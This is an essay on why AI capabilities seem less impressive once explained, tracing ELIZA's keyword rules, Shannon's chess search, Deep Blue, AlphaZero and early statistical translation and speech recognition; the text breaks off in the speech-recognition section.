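# Why AI capabilities seem less impressive once their workings are explained

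## The observation that explained machines stop seeming intelligent

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as artificial intelligence (AI), or as intelligence at all, once a machine has it. Playing chess well, translating between languages and taking dictation all once seemed to require thought. Machines now do all three, and many people who know roughly how they do it don't consider it thinking. Some observers call this moving the goalposts. Others reply that these tasks turned out to need less intelligence than people had supposed. The dispute matters for judging how close machines are to general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Excluding every explained success would make it look as if machines had made almost no progress, however capable they became, while including tasks that needed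 very little intelligence would overstate their progress.

The classic description of this change of mind is in Joseph Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966), which presented a program that held typed conversations in English. Before explaining the program, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, predicted how the explanation would change people's opinion of it. He wrote that AI programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once somebody explains a program's inner workings in plain language, the magic "crumbles away" and the observer sees a collection of procedures, each easy to follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to have this effect on ELIZA's reputation, and added that few programs had ever needed it more.

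Readers can experience this change with Weizenbaum's sample ELIZA conversation. The user has talked about a boyfriend, then a mother, then a father who is afraid of everybody. When the program asks what else comes to mind about the father, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether this is connected with the boyfriend having made the user come. To a reader who doesn't know how the program works, this looks like a therapist connecting two parts of the conversation.

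ELIZA scans the typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. Keywords are ranked, with "everybody" above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting up a sentence, and each of those has reassembly rules for building a reply from the pieces. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would handle "envy" or a nonsense verb the same way, because it doesn't use the word's meaning. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner with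 a good ear who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days", and politely asks how long you have been very unhappy these days.

ELIZA's reply to "Bullies" came from a queue of stored sentences. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, ELIZA makes an extra copy, changes "my" to "your", puts a stock opening in front and stores the result in the queue. Later, if the user's input contains no keyword, the program may print the oldest item in the queue. "Bullies" contained no keyword, and the oldest item was the sentence about the boyfriend, which could have followed any other input without a keyword.

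An explanation like this is a decomposition of a capability. It breaks the capability into simpler steps, none of which seems to need the capability itself. (ELIZA's decomposition rules, which split up sentences, are unrelated.) The discount is the drop in how impressive a machine's feat seems after its workings are explained. Readers who now find the question about the boyfriend less impressive have experienced the discount.

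### Where the sayings come from

Weizenbaum opened his paper with "It is said that to explain is to explain away", so he did not think the idea was new. Alan Turing had made a related remark in 1948. Over the following decades, people in and around AI shortened the idea to one-liners, and the attributions became confused. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, listed the main versions by date.

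The earliest version on the list is from 1971, when the AI researcher Donald Michie passed on a suggestion by a colleague, Bertram Raphael. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport quotes Michie's sentence in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*. It defines AI as a "collective name" for problems that people cannot yet get a computer to solve properly. Rapaport notes that, by this definition, a problem stops being AI when somebody solves it.

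Two more versions appeared in print in 1979. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody worked out how to make a computer play good checkers or solve a simple problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Douglas Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler corrects the quotation in *CV*, the list of sayings and coinages on his website, where he writes that he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970. That date relies on his memory, and the first appearance of the wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017. The correction changes the subject from the label on a research field to what people will accept as intelligence. Tesler's explanation was that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, so whatever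 a machine or an animal can do has to be something else.

The one-liner closest to Weizenbaum's point, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI", is anonymous and dates from September 1982. Others from those years are about usefulness or success rather than understanding. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" dates from May 1982, and "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984. The most famous, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest such attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer made it after McCarthy's death. Three widely read books repeat it, all relying on a single article from 2012. McCarthy may well have said something similar. In a 1992 Usenet exchange, which Rapaport reproduces, a writer credited him with a different line, that AI is everything we can't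 do with today's computers, but was unsure of the source.

These sayings variously concern whether a program works, whether it is useful and whether people understand it, and only the last has to do with the discount. In 1982 hardly anyone needed to separate these conditions. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps for getting a result, and programmers then mostly wrote theirs by hand, so when a program worked, somebody could usually explain it. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, whose connection strengths come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's rules. A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. Such a system can work and earn money even though nobody can say in full how it arrived at a given answer, so a joke about whether AI works can no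 longer substitute for one about whether people understand it.

The sayings are also weak evidence. Nearly all of them are complaints by people close to AI that others don't give the field credit, and nobody who coined one had measured anything.

In 1843, Ada Lovelace described a similar reaction with a different cause. Discussing the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, she warned in *Notes by the Translator* that people tend first to overrate a new and remarkable subject and then, "by a sort of natural reaction, to undervalue the true state of the case". In her account, this reaction comes from disappointment at discovering that their expectations were too high, which people can feel without ever learning how the engine works.

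Lovelace herself thought highly of the Analytical Engine because of how it worked. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, but the Analytical Engine was to take its orders from punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom, so it could carry out any series of operations the cards specified. Lovelace concluded that its powers had no fixed limit and extended as far as people's knowledge of mathematical analysis. Yet in the same note as her warning, she denied that the engine could originate anything.

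### What "impressive" runs together

Lovelace could rate the engine both very high and very low because being impressed by a machine involves several things. Awe is wonder at a feat. A capability judgement is an estimate of which tasks the system can do. Mind attribution is crediting it with mental capacities such as thinking, knowing or intending. Diagnostic value is how strongly success at one task indicates ability at others.

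Explaining how ELIZA works lowers nearly every judgement a reader might have made of it. The question about the boyfriend no longer inspires wonder, and nobody seems to have been connecting the user's remarks. The question loses even more of its value as evidence of other abilities. A person who asked it could presumably also say who had made the user come, and might guess why. ELIZA could do neither, because it discards what the user types, apart from the few sentences in the queue. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that keeping a conversation going does not show this. If a user mentioned being unmarried and later spoke of his wife, the program would not notice the contradiction. Weizenbaum left noticing such things to a future version, so a reader who had expected it of ELIZA must also lower their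 estimate of what the program can do. It can still produce conversations like the published one.

ELIZA is therefore a poor case to generalise from, because explaining it lowers several judgements at once. In other cases, those judgements can change separately. Someone who learns how a pocket calculator carries digits may lose any wonder at its nine-digit products but has no reason to expect fewer right answers. A teacher who finds out that a pupil memorised the answer sheet leaves the score unchanged but stops using it to predict the next exam result. A driver can be sure that a navigation system understands nothing about roads and still rely on its directions.

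We therefore learn very little from "I'm less impressed now" until the speaker says in which respect. Losing a sense of wonder at a machine can be mistaken for discovering that it is less capable. An explanation can justify a lower judgement of the machine's capability, but only by revealing something it cannot do, as the explanation of ELIZA does in the case of the unmarried man's wife.

### Habituation, renaming and the ELIZA effect

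People also stop marvelling at machines for reasons unrelated to explanation, most obviously habit. Someone who has dictated messages to a phone for years no longer finds it impressive, and may have no idea how it works. An explanation, by contrast, can make a program seem less intelligent within an afternoon, even to someone seeing it for the first time. In ordinary life, people usually get used to a technology while explanations of it spread, so it is hard to tell from anecdotes which one made the wonder fade.

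A subject can also lose the AI label without anyone thinking less of its programs. One early goal of AI was symbolic mathematics, meaning programs that factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate. O'Toole recounts that researchers made such progress that the subject left AI and became part of the study of algorithms. In a self-described cynical definition from 1994, collected by Rapaport, an engineer at Sun Microsystems recalled that menus and windows had once counted as an AI technique for making computers understand natural language, a menu being a list of the words the system understands. Funding also affects the use of the label. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes how work on AI's particular problems continued, often without the name, in periods when funders had lost faith in AI.

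Use of the label "AI" is spreading. Bender lists protein-structure prediction, Go programs, translation, transcription and recommendation systems among the things now sold as AI, and argues that lumping them together is part of the sales pitch. O'Toole also concedes that the old attitude may be obsolete. Whether a product is called "AI" depends heavily on the label's marketing value at the time, so the label is a poor measure of how intelligent people think the product is. The phrase "AI effect" also has another meaning. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use it to describe how people change their views about which traits are essentially human after reading about advances in AI.

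The ELIZA effect is the opposite error of crediting a computer system with understanding or thought because it produces fluent language. Weizenbaum had expected anyone who saw ELIZA's rules to realise that the program understood nothing. But as Bender retells it, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that her conversation with the program could stay private, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy. Weizenbaum had already reported in 1966 that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Knowing that something is a program is much less than having followed its rules, so these reactions don't show that people still see understanding in a program after a full explanation. They do show how much of the understanding people see in a program is their own assumption. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for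 this reason. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, rather than that he knows nothing about boats.

Bender extends the point to today's chatbots. She argues that readers have to imagine a mind behind any text and ask what it meant in order to make sense of the words, and that they do this by reflex even when a mechanical process produced them. That is a good reason to distrust fluency as evidence of a mind. Her further claim that language models, like ELIZA, ultimately only manipulate linguistic form is less useful for determining what they can do. Anyone can find ELIZA's limits by reading its rules for a few minutes, but finding a language model's limits requires testing it.

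## Chess: from the height of intellect to search and evaluation

The first people to program computers for chess hoped to learn about thought. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw took up the game as part of a wider interest in AI, and their 1958 program combined step-by-step search with rules of thumb from chess strategy. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

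Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book in which he quoted Tesler's saying about AI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reproduces the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could might exist one day, but it would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

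Chess had such prestige partly because people find it hard. In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that the game fascinates us because we are bad at it. Understanding a sentence seems much harder to program, but nobody holds tournaments in it, because almost everyone can do it. If Lanier is right, the prestige of chess was never good evidence of how much thinking the game requires.

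Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory, foresaw the argument that a strong chess program would start. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) observed that people generally believe skilful chess needs thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or "further restrict" their concept of thinking. The same paper contains the design that chess programs relied on for the next half-century.

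### How the machine chooses a move

A machine could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10^120. A machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because there are around 10^43 positions.

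Shannon's machine therefore looks only a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. The possible moves form a tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each legal move, and further branches for the replies. At the tips of the tree the machine applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. The one that Shannon offered as an illustration amounts to this:

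score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3n + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, n for bishops and knights together, p for pawns, w for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns) and m for legal moves. Suppose White has an extra knight, two fewer pawns, one more doubled pawn and six more legal moves. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, slightly better for White than being a pawn ahead. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so checkmate always outweighs any other advantage.

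The formula only works in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead, and the formula would show a huge advantage that disappears when Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position is quiet.

The machine uses minimax to choose a move from the scores at the tips. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the method assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black's replies to A lead to scores of 3 or 5, and Black's replies to B lead to 2 or 9. Black would choose the 3 after A and the 2 after B, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and White plays A. The 9 is irrelevant because Black will not allow it. For deeper searches, the machine works from the tips back to the root, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

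Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. After finding that A is worth 3, the program turns to B and evaluates the reply worth 2. Black can hold B to 2 or less, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other reply because its value cannot change the choice. The method is named after alpha and beta, the two bounds the program keeps on the scores that can still affect its choice.

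The saving depends on looking at good moves first. If the machine had come to the 9 before the 2, it would have had to examine both. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the smallest number of final positions that the program must evaluate in a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D single moves. When D is even, it is 2W^(D/2) − 1. In the example above, W and D are both 2, so the formula gives 3, which matches the three positions out of four that the machine examined. The saving is much greater in larger trees. For 40 moves per position and a depth of eight, ChessProgramming.org's *Alpha Beta* gives 6,553,600,000,000 positions without pruning and 5,119,999 with the best possible pruning.

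This breaks playing chess down completely into steps that a patient clerk could follow. Knowing only how the pieces move, the clerk could list the legal moves, add up the terms of the formula and compare the totals, without any idea what a good position looks like. The chess knowledge is in the formula, which people wrote.

Shannon was unimpressed by the simplest version of his own design. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at one evaluation per microsecond, and the program would still play weakly. He wrote that the method seemed to rely too much on "brute force", and compared it to a beginner with tremendous energy and accuracy but no experience. He cited an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon preferred a selective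 program that would follow forceful moves a long way and ignore pointless ones. His founding paper therefore already contained the complaint later made about Deep Blue, as a criticism of an inefficient method.

Knowing the design also lets people predict particular mistakes. A program that stops at a fixed depth can't detect a loss that lies beyond it, and may make pointless moves that delay the loss past that depth. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen. A program searching eight single moves ahead can put four pawns in the way, one after another, and evaluate the result as if it had lost only the pawns and saved the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect. A person who learns about it has good reason to judge chess programs less capable, at least those that have no remedy for it.

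### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, was a very fast and much more elaborate version of Shannon's design. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 chess-only chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and handed out positions to the others, which searched a few levels further and passed the last few levels to the chips. The usual figure for its speed, 200 million positions a second, applies to quiet positions. It averaged 126 million in searches of more than a minute during the match.

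In three minutes the machine could examine every line to a depth of about 12 single moves, six by each side, and it followed some lines much further. The program gave "credit" to forcing moves, such as checks with only one sensible answer, and used the credit to search deeper. In tests on two positions from the match, the builders estimated that even a smaller version of the machine followed some lines to about 40 single moves.

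Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, compared with the handful in Shannon's formula. One group scored rooks according to the pawns in front of them. A rook stuck behind its own pawn normally has little scope, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn and so leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had on an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this adjustment was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The machine also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared by hand by grandmasters, and used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to steer it towards popular opening moves. For positions with five or fewer pieces, it could look up the result.

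Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. Deep Blue won 3½–2½.

"Brute force" is a fair description of the machine's speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts it at 200 million positions a second, against two for Kasparov. But the phrase leaves out chess knowledge, which was most of what the team worked on between the two matches. That knowledge came largely from people, so including it doesn't obviously make the machine more impressive. It suggests that grandmasters and programmers had done some of the thinking in advance.

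### The reactions

Kasparov gave a clear example of the discount in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for Time about his 1996 match against Deep Blue. In the first game, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back, but felt that it would probably get good value, and he thought the push "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would regain the pawn, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice. This explanation did not make the move any weaker, but it removed his reason for thinking that the machine had a grandmaster's feel for a position. He asked whether a move is intelligent if the player makes it for entirely different reasons from a human's.

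Other people disagreed about Deep Blue even though they had the same facts. The New York Times collected their views after the 1996 match, in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon, who in 1957 had predicted a computer champion within ten years, said that Deep Blue did think, because it discarded useless possibilities and evaluated the rest, as people do, though in different proportions. He admitted that he had not expected brute force to play so large a part. The philosopher John Searle called the machine "a hunk of junk" and compared it to a pocket calculator. He objected that human intelligence requires consciousness, and no discovery about how Deep Blue searched would have answered this objection.

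"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the newspaper. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

Hofstadter changed his mind because chess programs improved, not because someone explained how they worked. Shannon had published their workings 29 years before *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Hofstadter knew about them when he made his guess. He had believed that such methods would never be enough to beat everyone. By 1996 the progress of the previous decade had persuaded him that they would be, although Deep Blue had just lost. His reversal follows the second of Shannon's two courses, and people often cite it as an example of moving the goalposts, but he was giving up a prediction about what chess requires because the evidence went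 against it. Once a program with no general intelligence can beat everyone at chess, doing so is no longer much of a sign of general intelligence. His other conclusion, that the machine was not thinking at all, needs a further argument about what thinking is.

Davis reviewed the same prediction after the 1996 match and judged that it had failed completely as a forecast. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, explain what checkmate is, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out which positions the machine played badly and steering towards them. Davis accepted that a faster machine might soon overcome this advantage in chess, as happened a year later, but held that the ability to step back would still matter everywhere else.

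IBM stated in the frequently asked questions on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, notes that IBM apparently took the term to mean the simulation of human thought. He replies that if any technique deserves to be called AI, it is minimax search with pruning and an evaluation function, which AI researchers had developed largely for problems like chess. He suspects a commercial motive, since the matches were publicity for IBM and "AI" had a poor reputation at the time.

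### McDermott's aeroplane

Three days after the 1997 match, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, replied in the New York Times to people who dismissed the result. He was also correcting himself, because he had told his introductory class the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. The longer original of his article is McDermott (1997), *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*.

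McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or chat about the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves without understanding any of them. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent, or it explains nothing. A single neuron, for example, shows no intelligence. He concluded that the computations of a truly intelligent computer would look as blind as Deep Blue's.

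He then asked how people know that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. The usual answer is that grandmasters aren't aware of it, but people are unaware of nearly everything that happens in their brains. McDermott doubted that grandmasters search like Deep Blue. But their skill might consist largely of comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. We call it insight when the right one simply occurs to a person, but we can see the trick when a computer laboriously checks all 10,000.

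The history of alpha-beta pruning supports McDermott's distrust of introspection. Human players prune all the time: once they see that a move loses the queen, they don't look for other ways it might be bad. But Turing, Shannon and other pioneers didn't include pruning in their programs, as John McCarthy noted in a talk that ChessProgramming.org quotes in *Template:Quote McCarthy on Alpha-Beta*. McCarthy concluded that people are not very good at identifying the heuristics they use. Mechanical search and human insight may seem different partly because we have a full record of how a program searches but almost no record of how a person thinks.

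McDermott ended by calling Deep Blue a little bit intelligent, and said that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same image fifteen months earlier to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a 1997 contribution to the mailing list Humanist, also used it, with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and a bird. Hofstadter compares playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, so the machine plays without thinking. McDermott instead compares thinking about chess to flying, and the human way of doing it to flapping. The image can't settle who is right, because each has already decided whether "thinking" names a result or a method. "Flying" plainly names a result, but it's less clear whether "thinking" does. For most purposes, what else the machine can do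 matters more, and McDermott and Hofstadter hardly differed on that.

### Programs that search less

If the trouble with Deep Blue was its blind search, AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, should have earned more credit, because it played as well with less searching. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge. A neural network replaced the handmade formula. For any position, the network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

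AlphaZero still searched, but with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It played out many imagined lines from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gave a high probability, moves that had led to high values so far, and moves it had seldom tried. The share of visits each move received became a second set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played itself in this way, and after each game the training adjusted the network's connection strengths, θ, to reduce

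l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, so the first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second penalises the network's guesses when they differ from the search's, and the third keeps the connection strengths from growing too large. The search improves on the network's guesses, and the network learns to produce the improved guesses without searching, so the next search starts from better ones.

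After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more "human-like" way to search, and they trace it to Shannon's preference for selective programs. It is human-like only in comparison with Stockfish, since 80,000 positions a second is still 40,000 times Schaeffer's figure for Kasparov.

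AlphaZero also partly weakened the criticism that chess programs were narrow. The same algorithm learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with far more possible positions, and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. But only the training method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

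A later DeepMind program chooses its moves without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position from ten million human games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these scores. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without working through any lines of replies.

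The largest version earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It had not memorised the answers. Nearly every new game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before, and the model solved 95% of the test puzzles even though only about 1% of their starting positions had appeared in the training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against people and programs may be hard to compare, that programs exploit its occasional tactical errors more effectively, and that people resign lost positions while programs play on. Playing on can save a lost game because, when several moves all look completely winning, the network may switch between them without a plan and sometimes lose its advantage. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in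 such positions, so the program was not entirely free of search. Search had also produced its training data, using about 24 years of computing time on a single machine.

Shannon and Simon thought that recognising familiar patterns is a large part of what chess masters do, so it would be odd for anyone who faulted Deep Blue for lacking a master's intuition to dismiss the program as merely recognising patterns. Such networks may also do more than that. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program on AlphaZero's model, with its external search switched off. They replaced the network's internal activity on a single square with activity from a slightly different position and measured how its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large for squares involved in future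 moves. A simple decoder could also identify the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity alone 92% of the time.

The positions were picked because they had one clearly best line, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in general. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found that the look-ahead varied greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the same network's learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. A network can evidently contain something like search without always acting on it, and we can't tell from the description "no explicit search" whether a network has this ability or is using it.

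The complaint about brute force therefore does not apply to the later programs, and anyone who meant it literally should think better of them. McDermott's complaint applies whatever the mechanism, because it was never about how the programs work. Davis could have established it without knowing anything about alpha-beta pruning, by asking Deep Blue what checkmate is. The network that plays at grandmaster level could not have answered either. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early OpenAI language model that could discuss poetry. It solved 66% of the puzzles and earned a rating of 1755 against other programs. Hofstadter had expected breadth and unbeatable chess to arrive together, but in this comparison the broader program was much the weaker player.

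Matches like Deep Blue's against a champion are no longer used to test AI, but Shannon's design is still in use. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes as the strongest engine of its time, relies on alpha-beta search, with a small neural network helping to evaluate positions. Learned evaluation can recognize things that search tends to miss, such as a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely even though it is losing by any count of the pieces. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024), a network without search finds the only move that reaches the fortress and correctly scores the position as a draw.

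Researchers have also begun to extract chess knowledge from machines and teach it to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about play. They kept those that another program could learn from examples and that were rare in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and practice may account for some of the gain. Still, some of the best players in the world apparently learned something from an explanation of a machine's play.

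## Translation and speech recognition: from understanding to probabilities

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers at IBM reduced translation and dictation to the same short calculation with probabilities. Both had long looked much harder than chess to do without understanding, because the fixed rules of chess let a program list every legal move, while nobody can list everything a sentence might mean. Neural networks have since replaced the IBM calculation with methods that work far better but are much harder to follow.

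The idea that a machine's success at a task can change how people regard it was already familiar when research on machine translation began. In *Mechanical Translation* (1952), the opening address at the first conference on the subject, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel recalled that people had until recently thought only a gifted and highly trained brain could solve certain systems of differential equations, which machines now solved in a fraction of a second. He asked whether machines might also do other work reserved for intelligent minds. Eight years later he had decided that they would not produce good translations.

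### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who finds his toy box after looking for it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and other languages almost certainly have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could do the same.

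Bar-Hillel aimed this argument at Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Neighbouring words can also mislead a program. If it takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool, it will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

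His colleagues usually responded that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He thought this was hopeless because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moments.

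Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a human editor would have to check everything. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A program might cut the possible readings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and people would think the job nearly done, even though the remaining work would take many times more effort than what had come before. Bar-Hillel (1962) later predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators.

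Bar-Hillel argued that translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world and that machines can't have such knowledge. The example supports the first claim very well, but his main support for the second was that he couldn't imagine how anyone would give a machine that knowledge.

### ALPAC and Pierce

The US government funded much of this research, and in 1964 it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to evaluate it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. After eight years, the project at Georgetown University had resorted to human editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In a test with physics papers, readers of unedited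 machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. Two failed to choose between "onion" and "bow". A biologist would resolve these ambiguities without hesitation, so they are examples of Bar-Hillel's problem in ordinary scientific prose. The committee quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who had concluded that adequate translation would come only when the machine could "understand" the text. The committee based its own recommendation more on cost and on its finding that there was no shortage of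 human translators.

Pierce made a similar case about speech in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. According to the speech researcher Sadaoki Furui (2015), in an article of the same title, Pierce argued that people take in surprisingly little of what reaches their ears and supply much of the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. Pierce inferred that general speech recognition would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money, and Furui reports that Bell Labs stopped its work on the subject for several years.

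### Choosing the most probable sentence

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge of it. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes how the group borrowed an idea from the study of telephone lines and other noisy channels. The group treated the sound reaching the microphone as a garbled version of the sentence the speaker had in mind. The recogniser had to work out which sentence had most probably produced that sound.

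Let W be a string of words and A the recorded sound. The recogniser wants the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. That is hard to estimate directly, but by Bayes' rule it equals P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A). The recording is the same whichever sentence the recogniser is considering, so P(A) can't affect the choice and drops out. What remains is

best sentence = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

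P(A | W) is how likely that sound would be if the speaker had said W. P(W), the prior, is how likely anyone is to say W. An engineer can estimate the two separately, the first from transcribed recordings and the second from any large body of text.

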